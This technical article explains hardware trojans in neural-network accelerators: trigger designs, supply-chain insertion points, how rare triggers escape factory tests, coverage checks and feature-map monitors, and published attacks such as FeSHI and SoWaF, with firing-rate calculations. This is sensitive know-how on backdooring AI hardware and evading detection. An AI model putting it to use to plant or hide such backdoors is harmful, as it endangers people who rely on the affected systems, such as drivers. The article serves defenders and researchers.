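# Hardware Trojans in Neural-Network Accelerators with Rare-Input Triggers

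## Accelerators, hardware trojans and who could insert one

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to an electronic circuit that stays inactive until a particular condition occurs. The trigger is that condition together with the circuitry that detects it. The payload is what the trojan does once active, such as corrupting a result, leaking data or stopping the chip. The chip otherwise works normally, so a trojan can go undetected through factory testing and years of use.

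Engineers have long studied trojans in general-purpose processors and cryptographic chips. Accelerators, the chips or parts of chips that run neural networks quickly, are a newer target. They now process images of road signs and medical scans. An attacker who controls what a camera points at also controls some of the numbers inside the chip.

### One image through an accelerator

A neural network performs a long series of simple calculations in stages called layers. Each layer takes in an array of numbers, combines them with weights, which are numbers fixed by training, and passes a new array, called a feature map, to the next layer.

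Suppose a car's camera takes a 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph of a stop sign. With three colour values per pixel, the photograph is 3,072 numbers. They start in external memory, next to the network's weights, because the accelerator's own memory is too small to hold everything. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), a review of attacks on these chips, describes the usual arrangement, in which a bus connects separate memory chips to an accelerator with small, fast buffers. The memory controller, the block that moves data between the external memory and the accelerator, loads a piece of the photograph and the weights for the first layer into the buffers. The numbers then go to the processing elements, a large array of small arithmetic units working in parallel.

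In a convolutional network, a common kind for images, the first layer slides small grids of weights across the picture. One such grid, or filter, might cover 3 by 3 pixels in all three colours, which makes 27 weights. At each position the processing elements compute

y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₇x₂₇

where the x's are the pixel values under the filter, the w's are its weights and b is a constant from training. A further step usually turns negative results into zero. If the chip pads the edges of the picture, one filter produces a 32-by-32 grid of results. Sixteen filters produce sixteen grids, or 16,384 numbers, at a cost of 442,368 multiplications. Those 16,384 numbers are the first feature map. The memory controller may write them out to external memory and fetch them again as the input to the second layer, and so on until the last layer gives one score for each type of sign. The highest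 score should belong to "stop".

Three features of this process matter for trojans. First, Lee and colleagues note that accelerators generally move data in a predetermined pattern, without the data-dependent branches of ordinary software. Second, designers often store weights and feature-map values in only a few bits each, and an 8-bit number has only 256 possible values. Third, a processing element receives only two numbers to multiply, with nothing to indicate whether they came from a stop sign or a tree. A trojan in that unit has access only to those local values, while one in the memory controller has access to whole feature maps as they pass through.

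### Triggers and payloads

Lee and colleagues list payloads at nearly every point on this route. Published attacks have altered weights, the arithmetic circuits, the connections between processing elements, the clock, and the feature maps that the memory controller writes back to external memory. Other payloads leak information or drain a battery.

A few of these trojans have no trigger and are always on. Lee and colleagues call this rare, since tests are likely to reveal a permanent effect. Most trojans activate only under a condition that is very unlikely to occur during a test.

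Triggers come in two main kinds. A combinational trigger depends only on the values present at one moment. In the simplest version, which Jain, Zhou and Guin, in *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection*, use as their example, a single logic gate watches several wires and outputs 1 only when every wire carries a 1. A sequential trigger also contains memory, so it depends on a history of values. It might count how often a condition has occurred, or require several events in the right order. If x is what the trigger circuit receives at time t, and T is 1 when the trojan is active, then

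combinational: T(t) = f(x(t))

sequential: T(t) = h(s(t), x(t)), with s(t+1) = g(s(t), x(t))

A combinational trigger activates the trojan whenever the right values appear. A sequential trigger also depends on the stored state s, so the same photograph can be harmless at one time and activate the trojan at another, depending on which photographs came before it. The relevant history can instead be a series of memory accesses. Lee and colleagues describe triggers that respond when the accelerator accesses one memory address many times, which its regular schedule would not normally make it do.

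Jain and colleagues add a third kind, the analog trigger, in which charge builds up on a tiny capacitor as a nearby wire switches. They note that it is also a special kind of sequential trigger, with the charge as its memory.

### What each supplier could change, and what it would know

Few companies make a chip from start to finish. *SALTY* (2025), a paper on trojan detection, points out that Nvidia, Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom all design chips and pay others to manufacture them. Chip designers also buy parts of their designs from other companies. A trojan could therefore enter at several points, and Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) argue in *Evil from Within* that a single rogue party can often insert one.

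**The IP supplier** sells ready-made pieces of circuit design, called IP blocks, often as register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which engineers use to describe a digital circuit before software turns it into gates. The supplier could put a trojan anywhere in its own block, and that block can be the entire accelerator. Warnecke and colleagues built their trojan into a commercial IP block of this kind. The supplier knows its own circuit in detail but may know little about the chip around it.

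**The chip integrator** joins the blocks and owns the overall design. A dishonest employee there could change the RTL with full knowledge of how the memory controller, buffers and processing elements fit together. Warnecke and colleagues observe that if the designer is the attacker, defenders may have no clean version of the circuit to compare against, and the designer would also control any formal verification (a mathematical proof about the circuit's behaviour).

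**The design-tool vendor** supplies the software that converts RTL into gates and then into a physical layout. A subverted tool could add circuitry after engineers have reviewed the RTL. The tool processes the complete design, but an attacker would probably have to prepare the change before seeing that design, which makes a precisely targeted trojan harder to build. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) names subverted tools as a threat but excludes them to focus on what happens after the design is complete.

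**The foundry** manufactures the chip from the layout. It could add, remove or replace gates, but it has to work out from the geometry which part of the circuit does what. Dorschel and colleagues study an attacker who swaps one standard logic cell for another from the same library. They argue that a single employee with access to the files could do this, as could an outsider who intercepted the files on their way to the foundry. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) notes that a foundry might alter only some chips in a batch, in which case cutting open a few and finding them clean proves little about the others.

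In Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, an expert named Hicks calls it "a lot easier" to put a trojan in an IP block than to add one at the foundry. The foundry route looks less difficult in *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, where Perez and Pagliarini (2021) altered a finished layout, had the chip manufactured, and found that the trojan worked in every sample they tested. The insertion took a little over an hour. But their targets were cryptographic circuits and their payload leaked a key. A trojan meant to change how a network reads one type of road sign needs more planning, so the insertion time is a poor guide to how long such an attack would take.

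How an attacker can avoid detection also depends on who tests the chip. Jain and colleagues assume that production tests take place at the foundry, where an attacker can study the test patterns and choose a trigger that those patterns never activate. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) instead assumes that the designer runs the final tests. Its attacker makes the arithmetic circuits wear out early, but the errors begin only after the chip has passed.

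A cryptographic chip usually runs a published algorithm, but neural networks have no such standard, as Lee and colleagues stress, and they differ in layout, number format and weights. Warnecke and colleagues add that when a general-purpose accelerator is being made, the network it will eventually run usually does not exist yet. None of the four suppliers would then know which weight to change to turn "stop" into something else.

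An attacker who doesn't know which network a chip will run has several options. The crudest is a payload that damages any network's results. Warnecke and colleagues leave the trojan programmable, so that somebody can load the details after the chip is in use, but that person must first get access to the device and extract the network from it. They think states and multinational corporations could do this, which seems a fair reading of how much work is involved. *HAMLOCK* (2025) describes a backdoor split between the model and the chip, for custom chips in small devices. There, customers send their trained network to the hardware manufacturer, so the attacker receives it without having to extract it.

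### Four ways to misread a stop sign

A car that reads a stop sign as "right of way" may have a trojan in its accelerator, but at least three other attacks produce the same mistake without altering the accelerator.

In an adversarial example, the attacker changes only what the camera records, perhaps with a few stickers whose pattern exploits a weakness in the network. The weights are unchanged and the chip multiplies correctly, so the network itself computes "right of way" for that picture.

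An attacker can plant a backdoor in the model's weights by adding pictures to the training data that show stop signs with a small yellow square, all labelled "right of way". The network learns the association and then misreads stop signs that carry the square, while still reading ordinary ones correctly. Here too, the chip works as designed, and the memory holds exactly the weights that the developer delivered.

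With an induced fault, both the network and the chip start out sound, and the attacker disturbs them during operation. The best-known method is Rowhammer, which reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighboring rows. Random flips often do little harm to a network, but Lee and colleagues cite work in which 10 to 20 well-chosen flips reduced a network to guessing, and an experiment that flipped about 20 bits in 100 seconds or less. They also cite faults that cause errors only on selected inputs, which is what the stop-sign attacker wants. More recently, *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports that University of Toronto researchers cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping one bit in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU). Nvidia recommended error-correcting memory as a defense, but *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026) describes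 a newer attack, GPUThor, that casts doubt on it.

A hardware trojan does its damage through an altered circuit and leaves the weights in memory unchanged. Warnecke and colleagues built one that, once programmed, recognises the target network's weights as they stream into the accelerator and replaces 30 of them. The network then classifies a stop sign as "right of way" if the image contains a certain pattern, and classifies other signs as before. A cryptographic check of the stored weights finds nothing wrong, because the false values exist only inside the chip.

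An investigator can tell most of these cases apart by comparing the weights in memory with the developer's file and by running the same photograph and file on a chip they trust.

| Attack | What the attacker changed | Do the weights in memory match the developer's file? | Does a trusted chip also misread the sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | The scene or the picture | Yes | Yes |
| Backdoor in the weights | The weights, before delivery | Yes, but the file itself is bad | Yes |
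| Induced fault in memory | Stored bits, during use | No, until someone reloads them | No |
| Hardware trojan | The circuit | Yes | No |

Real investigations are less clear-cut than the table suggests, because some induced faults never change the weights. An attacker can disturb the chip's clock or power supply, and Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which glitches in 0.1% of clock cycles significantly reduced accuracy. An investigator can't distinguish such a glitch from a trojan using a single wrong answer. Running the same photograph again helps if the trigger is combinational, since the trojan's error should recur each time, whereas the glitch lasts only as long as the attacker keeps interfering. If the trigger is sequential, the investigator would have to replay the earlier inputs as well.

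### Whether anyone has found one in use

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed any hardware trojan in a deployed AI chip. Researchers built the trojans described in the literature themselves.

Publicly confirmed cases are nearly as scarce for chips in general. *A Survey of Chip-Based Hardware Backdoors* (Sahu, 2024) found a "striking lack of publicly confirmed real-world instances". The most famous allegation is Bloomberg's 2018 report of spy chips on Supermicro server boards. The companies firmly denied it, and no definitive evidence has followed. Papers on trojans, including *ATTRITION* (2022), also cite a "backdoor" that researchers reported in a military-grade chip, which was not an AI chip. Its manufacturer disputed the claim.

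In July 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). This is the closest thing to an accusation of a trojan in AI hardware, although the alleged function was a remote "kill switch" rather than a trigger hidden in the data. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (quoted in Sun, 2025). CPO Magazine later noted that no public evidence supported the accusation.

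Two stories from late 2026 do not confirm a hardware trojan in an AI chip, though they could be mistaken for confirmation. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to verify where advanced AI chips are. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), one option would have the chip itself signal its location. This feature would meet a publicly known legal requirement, so it would not be a trojan in the sense used here. In October the security company Eclypsium showed that it could remotely change a model's weights on Nvidia hardware in under a minute, without the user noticing. The altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, reports the demonstration and Nvidia's reply that strong memory protections block this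 route. The report describes tampering with weights and mentions no planted circuit.

Whether the lack of known cases is reassuring depends on the reason for it. Sahu suggests that good backdoors are very hard to detect and can pass for accidental flaws, and that companies are reluctant to disclose them, which would explain the lack of known cases even if trojans exist. But Sahu also suggests that inserting one is not worth the risk to the attacker, which would mean that few people have tried. The Eclypsium demonstration gives this last explanation some support, since an attacker who can rewrite a model's weights remotely has less reason to corrupt a chip years in advance.

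## Why ordinary testing misses a rare trigger

Engineers repeatedly test both the chip and the neural network that runs on it before the chip is sold. A trojan escapes detection if its trigger never fires during these tests, or if it fires and nobody recognises the effect. The chance of escape depends on how rare the trigger is in the test data, which can differ from how rare it is in other kinds of data.

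### Rare in one source, common in another

The firing rate of a trigger is the probability that one input from a stated source activates it. If D is the source, and T(x) is 1 when input x activates the trigger, the firing rate is

p = P(T(x) = 1), where x comes from D

*Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) gives an example of a rare pattern: a byte whose last four bits mirror its first four. Sixteen of the 256 possible bytes have this symmetry, so random bytes fire the trigger one time in 16. In English text stored in ASCII, the only letters that fit are f, B and Z, which make up roughly 2% of the characters. A stream of decimal digits never fires the trigger, because no digit has a symmetrical code.

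Image triggers can also fire at very different rates on random noise and on photographs. Suppose a trigger watches two neighboring pixels, each a number from 0 to 255, and fires when they differ by more than 128. In random noise this happens about a quarter of the time. In a photograph neighboring pixels usually have similar values, so the trigger fires only when a sharp edge falls between those two. Another trigger might need all 27 values under a 3-by-3 colour filter to be 255. An overexposed sky can easily meet this condition, but the probability in random noise is about 10⁻⁶⁵.

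Hardware engineers usually measure rarity with random data. Jayasena and Mishra's *Design for Trust Utilizing Rareness Reduction* defines the rareness of a signal (the value on one wire) as the smaller of its probabilities of being 0 and of being 1. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so with random bits its output is 1 a quarter of the time. If that output and another random bit feed a second AND gate, the second gate outputs 1 an eighth of the time. The paper also compares six designs for a 64-bit adder, a type of circuit that accelerators contain in large numbers. All six compute the same sum, but one contained much rarer signals than the others, partly because it chained gates of a single type, and so would give an attacker more places to hide a trigger. The comparison used 10,000 random input patterns, and the same signals could be more or less rare when the chip processes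 photographs.

How rarely a trigger fires also depends on whether one input means one multiplication or one whole picture. Suppose a trigger in a single processing element waits for one particular pair of 8-bit numbers. There are 65,536 possible pairs, so with random numbers the trigger fires on average once in 65,536 multiplications. The first layer of the stop-sign network described earlier needs 442,368 multiplications per picture. If 256 processing elements share these equally, each does 1,728, and the trigger fires on about 2.6% of random pictures from that layer alone.

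### What the standard tests exercise

Nobody can test every input. There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images made of 3,072 8-bit numbers. Engineers have to test a tiny sample, which they normally choose to find accidental errors.

Manufacturers test chips for defects, such as a wire stuck permanently at 0 or 1. For each possible defect, software uses the chip's design to find an input pattern that would make the defect visible at the outputs. A pattern that reveals a wire stuck at 0 has to set that wire to 1, so the full set of patterns gives nearly every wire both values. A trigger, however, usually needs several wires to take their rare values at the same time, and the procedure does not require this. If the foundry added the trojan, its wires are not in the design the software uses. If the trojan was already in the design, the software calculates the expected outputs from the infected version,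 so an infected chip matches them.

In *MERO*, Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues measured how often factory test patterns fire a trigger by accident. They simulated large random samples of trojans in eight small benchmark circuits, building each trigger from signals that took their rare value at most 20% of the time. The patterns fired 75% of the two-signal triggers but only 20% of the four-signal ones. For c6288, a multiplier and so the closest of the eight circuits to a processing element, the share fell from 55% to 3%.

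Random simulation did much better on the same trojans. Before manufacture, engineers run a software model of the circuit on many random inputs and check the outputs against the specification. In the experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, 100,000 random patterns fired 89% of the four-signal triggers, and almost all of those in the multiplier. Lyu and Mishra tested harder triggers in *Automated Trigger Activation by Repeated Maximal Clique Sampling*. With eight signals, each below 10%, the same number of random patterns fired only 19% of the multiplier's triggers. In two larger designs, a memory controller and a processor, they used signals below 0.5% and ran a million random tests. None of the 1,000 triggers sampled for each design fired. Tests designed to reach rare signals do far better, but a trigger that needs a sequence of inputs can be even harder to fire, and one such trojan did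 not activate in seven days of simulation.

Some triggers escape because the test is short. FINN is a software tool that turns a trained network into an accelerator for an FPGA, a chip that users can rewire after purchase. Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026), in *FINN-Tro*, point out that FINN checks the accelerator with a single input and resets the circuit before each check. They added trojans that count images, including some that fire on every fifth image. These triggers aren't rare, but FINN's check missed them because firing them takes five images in a row without a reset.

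Engineers also use code coverage, the share of the RTL code that has run in simulation, to measure how thoroughly they have tested a design. *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues, 2010) gives a small example of why full coverage proves little. Two control bits decide which value a circuit outputs, and the output is malicious only when both bits are 1. Tests that set the bits to 00, 01 and 10 run every line of code and produce the correct output each time, so they reach full coverage without trying the combination that triggers the attack.

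Coverage checks can still catch a careless attacker. In *On Hardware Trojan Design and Implementation at Register-Transfer Level*, Zhang and Xu tested 20 publicly available trojans and found that ordinary verification missed all of them. Coverage checks and a search for unused logic, proposed by Hicks and colleagues, together flagged all 20 because parts of the malicious code had sat idle. Zhang and Xu then redesigned the triggers of 24 trojans so that normal testing activated every part at some point, but never all the parts together. The redesigned trojans escaped six kinds of coverage measure and the search for unused logic. In *Defeating UCI*, Sturton, Hicks and colleagues had already built malicious circuits that passed design tests and evaded that search.

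The customer can also run the network on a few thousand labelled pictures and count the correct answers. Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) explain in *Neural Trojans* that this test is weak because the customer has only legitimate data. In their example, the network reads handwritten digits and the trigger is a 4 in a printed font, so the customer could test any number of handwritten digits without presenting the trigger. Their trojan is in the network's weights, but the argument applies equally to one in a circuit. In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, Clements and Lao (2018) simulated a hardware trojan that altered on average 0.03% of the neurons in one layer, and reported that the test data did not reveal it.

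### The chance of missing a trigger

Suppose the test inputs are independent and come from a source with firing rate p. One test misses the trigger with probability 1 − p, so

P(N tests all miss) = (1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

where the approximation holds for small p. The chance that at least one test fires the trigger is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When N is much smaller than 1/p, this is roughly pN, so doubling the number of tests only doubles a small chance.

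The same formula shows how much a clean result can rule out. After N tests without a firing, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a run of luck would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

p ≈ 3/N

*How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) describes a trojan for chips that run language models and reports, as evidence of stealth, that 50,000 to 100,000 random inputs never activated the payload. Even with 100,000 inputs, this result only shows that the firing rate on random inputs is probably below 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a chip that handled a million such inputs a day would still fire about 30 times daily. The rate on real text might be considerably higher or lower. The experiment is good evidence that a short random simulation would miss the trojan, but it only weakly supports the claim that the trojan would remain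 inactive in use.

How does an attacker reach a rate far below anything that tests can measure? The usual way is to require several signals at once. If k signals are independent and signal i takes its trigger value with probability pᵢ, then

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Lyu and Mishra's larger designs use eight trigger signals, each with a probability below 0.005, so if the signals are independent, the probability that all eight occur together is less than 10⁻¹⁸. A trigger can also be rare when its individual signals are common. The language-model trojan compares pairs of internal values, and each comparison is true for about half of all inputs. Twenty independent comparisons of that kind would all be true for about one in a million inputs, but a defender looking for rarely active wires would not flag any of them.

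### When the signals are not independent

The product rule can badly overestimate or underestimate how often rare values coincide. Lyu and Mishra include a small circuit in which one signal takes its rare value only when two particular inputs are both 0, and another only when the same two inputs differ. With random inputs, each happens a quarter of the time, so the rule predicts that they coincide once in 16 tests, but the two conditions can never hold together.

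Perhaps more often, multiplying the signals' probabilities makes a trigger look rarer than it is. In a benchmark circuit called s35932, Lyu and Mishra sampled 1,000 triggers, each requiring eight signals to take values that each occur less than 10% of the time. If the signals were independent, each trigger would fire with probability below 10⁻⁸, and 100,000 random tests should have fired about one of the 1,000 at most. The tests fired all 1,000, which means that many signals in that circuit must be correlated.

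Zhang and Xu's results contain a similar puzzle. They varied how rarely the triggers of their 24 trojans fired and estimated each rate per clock cycle, one tick of the chip's internal clock. Ordinary verification caught 11 trojans at an estimated rate of 10⁻⁸, seven at 10⁻¹⁰ and none at 10⁻¹⁶. Tests just long enough to fire about half the triggers at 10⁻⁸ should have fired almost none at 10⁻¹⁰, if both estimates were right. Zhang and Xu say their formula ignores dependence between signals because accounting for it would have taken too much simulation. This omission is the most likely explanation for the seven detections. Because a chip runs so many cycles each second, triggers also fire more often than their per-cycle rates suggest. At 100 million cycles a second, a rate of 10⁻⁸ means about one firing per second, and 10⁻¹⁶ means about one every three years.

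Values inside a neural network are likely to be statistically dependent. When a 3-by-3 filter with three input channels moves one pixel to the side, 18 of its 27 inputs stay the same, so neighboring values in a feature map tend to be high or low together. The trigger in *HAMLOCK* fires only when every neuron it monitors produces an unusually large value at once. If there were three such neurons and each was that active on 1% of photographs, the product rule would give one firing per million photographs. But neurons that respond to related shapes could easily be that active together far more often. Measuring the actual rate requires counting firings on realistic images, and for very low rates the count would need more images than anyone has.

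### One trigger, 10,000 cameras

Consider a trigger that fires on one photograph in ten million, so p = 10⁻⁷. A customer tests the accelerator on 1.28 million photographs, which is about the size of the training set in ImageNet, a standard collection for image recognition. The chance of at least one firing is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,280,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.128) ≈ 12%

The trojan therefore has an 88% chance of getting through testing without firing once. The customer then installs the chip in 10,000 cameras that each record 30 frames a second, around the clock. Together they process 10,000 × 30 × 86,400, or about 26 billion, frames a day. If those frames resemble the test photographs, the trigger fires by accident about 2,600 times a day.

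A test of 1.28 million photographs with no firings would not have warned the customer. The 3/N bound on the firing rate would be about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, which still allows some 60,000 accidental firings a day across the cameras. The next table gives the same two calculations for other firing rates.

| Firing rate per photograph | Chance of firing in a test on 1.28 million photographs | Accidental firings across 10,000 cameras |
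|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | Over 99.99% | About 260,000 a day |
| 10⁻⁷ | 12% | About 2,600 a day |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.13% | About 26 a day |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0013% | About one every four days |
| 10⁻¹³ | 0.000013% | About one a year |

Successive video frames are nearly identical, so accidental firings would come in bursts. The daily average stays the same, but there would be fewer separate incidents than the table suggests. For the same reason, a million test frames from a few hundred video clips are a much weaker test than a million unrelated photographs.

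An attacker needs a much rarer trigger to avoid accidental firings in use than to pass the test. The cameras process 1.28 million frames in a little over four seconds. A trigger rare enough to fire by accident only once a year across all of them has almost no chance of firing in the customer's test. To have a 95% chance of firing it, the customer would need about 3 × 10¹³ photographs, or around 950 years of testing at 1,000 photographs a second. An attacker who targets a single camera can use a less rare trigger, since a rate of 10⁻⁹ per frame already means only about one accidental firing a year.

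The attacker can't make the trigger arbitrarily rare, however. Someone has to be able to produce the triggering input, perhaps through a dirty lens and in poor light, and a trigger that tolerates such variation will also accept more ordinary images. Extreme rarity can also leave traces in the design. In Zhang and Xu's experiment, coverage checks and the search for unused logic found none of the trojans with a trigger rate of 10⁻¹⁶, but three at 10⁻¹⁸ and five at 10⁻²⁰. To reach those lower rates, the attacker had to build triggers from parts so rarely active that some stayed idle throughout testing, and the checks flag idle circuitry.

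### Errors that the network absorbs

A trojan that fires is exposed only if someone notices the result, and small errors often don't change a neural network's answer. Suppose a network gives "stop" a score of 9 and its next choice a score of 4. A payload that lowers the first score by 2 and raises the second by 2 leaves the answer unchanged. Errors can also disappear before they reach the final scores. If a payload changes −3 to −40 just before the step that sets negative results to zero, the next layer receives a zero either way.

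Later neurons can filter out a change made in one layer. Because each operation has only a minor influence on the final answer, Clements and Lao expected that an attacker would usually have to alter several operations. Ordinary circuits can also mask errors. In one of the circuits that Chakraborty and colleagues tested, random patterns fired 93% of the four-signal triggers, but only 30% of the trojans both fired and changed an output the tester could see.

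Checking summary statistics of the values inside the network may not help. In *FeSHI*, Odetola, Khalid and colleagues (2021) set half the values in one feature map to zero and found that its range, mean and spread changed only slightly. A monitor that tracked only those three figures would probably have missed the change. The shape of the distribution changed drastically, however, so a monitor that compared whole distributions would have had a better chance of detecting it. This was a small demonstration on one layer of a simple digit-recognition network.

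The network's ordinary mistakes can also make a trojan's effect on accuracy hard to detect. The mildest trojan that Ahmed and colleagues built lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. If a network is right 90% of the time, its measured accuracy on 1,000 new images has a standard error of about 0.95 points, so a customer who saw such a drop would have little reason to suspect the chip. Comparing the answer for each image with that of a reference model, a trusted version of the same computation, would separate the trojan's errors from the network's own.

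An earlier trojan relied more heavily on this tolerance. Odetola, Mohammed and Hasan (2019), in *A Stealthy Hardware Trojan Exploiting the Architectural Vulnerability of Deep Learning Architectures*, chose their trigger after studying the network's internal values on 100 images, then ran 1,000 images through the infected design. The trigger fired on 20 of them, and each time the payload replaced the next image with one the attacker had stored. At that 2% rate, the chance of a 1,000-image test passing without a firing is about two in a billion, so the trojan is stealthy, as they call it, only if the tester accepts up to 20 wrong answers as the network's normal mistakes. Liu and colleagues think testers often would, since people expect a neural network to be wrong occasionally and do not treat every error as a sign of malice.

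The same tolerance limits the attacker. A car that films a stop sign for two seconds captures 60 frames, and if its software combines them, one wrong answer may make no difference. To send the car through the junction, the payload would have to change the answer decisively in many frames, which would be much easier to find afterwards in the car's records, if it kept any.

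## Triggers that respond to one rare value inside the network

The simplest trigger an attacker can put deep inside an accelerator checks whether one number from a feature map falls in a chosen range. The check needs little circuitry, and the attacker doesn't have to place a sticker in front of the camera. However, the attacker loses some control over when the trojan activates, because any image that happens to produce a number in that range will activate it.

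### Matching the values that one image produces

Clements and Lao, whose simulated trojan appeared in the previous section, kept control by starting from a single image. Their attacker works in the supply chain of a chip with a trained network's weights permanently wired into it. The attacker therefore knows the architecture and every weight, but has neither the training data nor the test data.

The attacker runs the chosen image through the network as far as the target layer and records the values that arrive there. Each neuron in that layer produces one value of the layer's output. The attacker then searches for a small set of these neurons whose altered outputs would change the network's final answer. The search adapts a method for making adversarial examples, but changes values inside the network instead of pixels. The trigger fires when the arriving values closely resemble the recorded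 ones.

Clements and Lao tried this on two seven-layer networks, one that classified handwritten digits from MNIST and one that sorted small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes. The fifth layer of the digit network has 5,880 neurons. Making the network misclassify a chosen test image took changes to about two of them on average (0.03%), and forcing one particular wrong answer took about 23 (0.39%). In the photograph network's fifth layer, which has 1,024 neurons, the figures were about two and nine. Misclassifying random noise often took fewer changes than misclassifying a test image, and in one layer of the photograph network it took only about a ninth as many.

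The infected networks gave the same answers as the clean ones on the remaining test images. But Clements and Lao built no circuit, so they did not have to decide how closely the values must match for the trigger to fire reliably without also firing on other images. Chen, Huang and colleagues point out in *Hardware Trojan Design and Detection with Formal Verification to Deep Neural Network* that the method attacks only the image the attacker prepared.

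### Picking a rare value from the statistics

In the input interception attack, which Odetola and colleagues published in 2019, the attacker is an outside designer whom a company hires to turn a trained network into an FPGA design. The company supplies the architecture, the weights and some validation images for checking the hardware's output. By running 100 of these images, the attacker learns how the values in one layer are distributed. The trigger fires when any value in that layer falls in a range between three and four standard deviations from the mean, so the attacker does not need to choose a particular image to activate it.

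This was the trojan that fired on 20 of 1,000 images. It increased the number of lookup tables, the small programmable blocks that make up an FPGA's logic, by 0.9% in the digit network and 2.1% in the photograph network. It increased processing time by less than 0.03% in both.

As a defense, Odetola and colleagues suggested dividing the layers among unrelated designers so that nobody sees the whole network. Two later attacks from the same group suggest this is not enough. *SoWaF* (Odetola and Hasan, 2021) assumes an attacker who receives only the middle layers and validation data for them. The attacker counts how often the validation data produces values in each range at one position in a feature map, then picks a range that rarely occurs.

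FeSHI, the feature-map attack that Odetola and colleagues published later in 2021, assumes similarly limited access. Its three versions check every value in a layer, every value in one channel (the grid that one filter produces), or a single value. In the first layer of LeNet, a small digit-recognition network, the first version checks 3,456 values and the second checks 576.

| Attack | What the attacker has | What the attacker lacks | Measured firings |
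|---|---|---|---|
| Clements and Lao | Architecture and all weights | Training and test data | No changed answers on test images |
| Input interception, Odetola and colleagues | Architecture, weights and validation images | Training and test data | 20 in 1,000 images |
| SoWaF, Odetola and Hasan | Middle layers and validation data for them | First and last layers, original images | 5 to 9 in each set of 200 |
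| FeSHI, Odetola and colleagues | Some middle layers and validation feature maps | First and last layers, original images | 10 to 20 in each set of 200 (whole layer), 4 to 15 (one channel), 0 to 5 (one value) |

The SoWaF and FeSHI counts come from attacks on the first layer, which the attacker does not receive under either threat model. Both papers report similar behaviour in later layers.

These triggers are not rare by the standards of the previous section. FeSHI's payload sets most of a feature map to zero, and zeroing about 92% of LeNet's first layer reduced accuracy by 90 percentage points. If the whole-layer version did this to 5% to 10% of images, overall accuracy would fall by roughly 4 to 9 points. A customer with a few hundred labelled digits would probably notice, since networks usually classify about 99% of MNIST digits correctly.

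The added circuitry may also be visible. In their summary, Odetola and colleagues report up to 2% more lookup tables, but they measured increases of 5.2% to 6.8% for the basic attack on LeNet. Checking one value in the first layer instead of all 3,456 saved little circuitry, perhaps because the payload accounts for most of the addition. The versions differed more in speed. Checking the whole first layer made processing 7% slower, while checking one value in the next layer added two clock cycles to nearly 600,000. A customer who knew how long the accelerator should take could detect the 7% delay but would have much more trouble detecting the two-cycle delay.

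All three attacks by this group depend on validation data that resembles what the chip will process later. Odetola and colleagues therefore suggest checking an outside designer's work with unrelated data. Such data can still test the arithmetic, but a trigger chosen from it may never fire in use, or may fire constantly and so be easier to find.

### Three standard deviations at 30 frames a second

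Suppose a trigger checks one value once per frame, and that this value follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. It lies more than three standard deviations from its mean, on either side, with probability 0.0027. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 2,592,000 frames a day, so

one value: 2,592,000 × 0.0027 ≈ 7,000 firings a day

two independent values together: 2,592,000 × 0.0027² ≈ 19 a day

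three independent values together: 2,592,000 × 0.0027³ ≈ 0.05 a day, or one in about 20 days

A statistically rare event is therefore common in video. Adding two more values to the trigger makes the event about 140,000 times rarer, but only if the values are independent and closely follow a bell curve.

FeSHI relies on the first assumption. Odetola and colleagues argue that training usually starts from normally distributed weights, that images are also normally distributed, and that combining the two gives a normal result. This argument is weak because training changes the weights, photographs often have lopsided ranges of brightness, and the product of two normal variables isn't normal. A better argument is that each output is the sum of many terms, and such sums tend towards a bell curve. But this tendency is weakest far from the mean, where the trigger's range lies. The histograms in FeSHI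 look roughly bell-shaped, but they pool values from many positions and so reveal little about the extremes at any one position.

Measurements of other networks also show most values near the middle of the distribution and a few far from it. *QuantDemoire* (2025), a paper on an image-restoration network, found that most values in one layer roughly followed a normal distribution, with occasional extreme outliers. Kim, Yim and colleagues (2018), in *Convolutional Neural Network Quantization using Generalized Gamma Distribution*, plotted the values in four layers of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. They were nearly symmetrical around zero only in the first of these layers. After ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, the remaining values fitted a gamma distribution better than a normal one, which has a lighter tail.

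ReLU also produces many zeros. *Intra-layer Nonuniform Quantization for Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (2016) found that most values were zero in every convolutional layer it plotted from VGG-16, another image classifier. The remaining values are often small. *Hardware Efficient Approximate Convolution with Tunable Error Tolerance for CNNs* (2026) reports that a version of LeNet could skip about 88% of its multiplications without losing accuracy.

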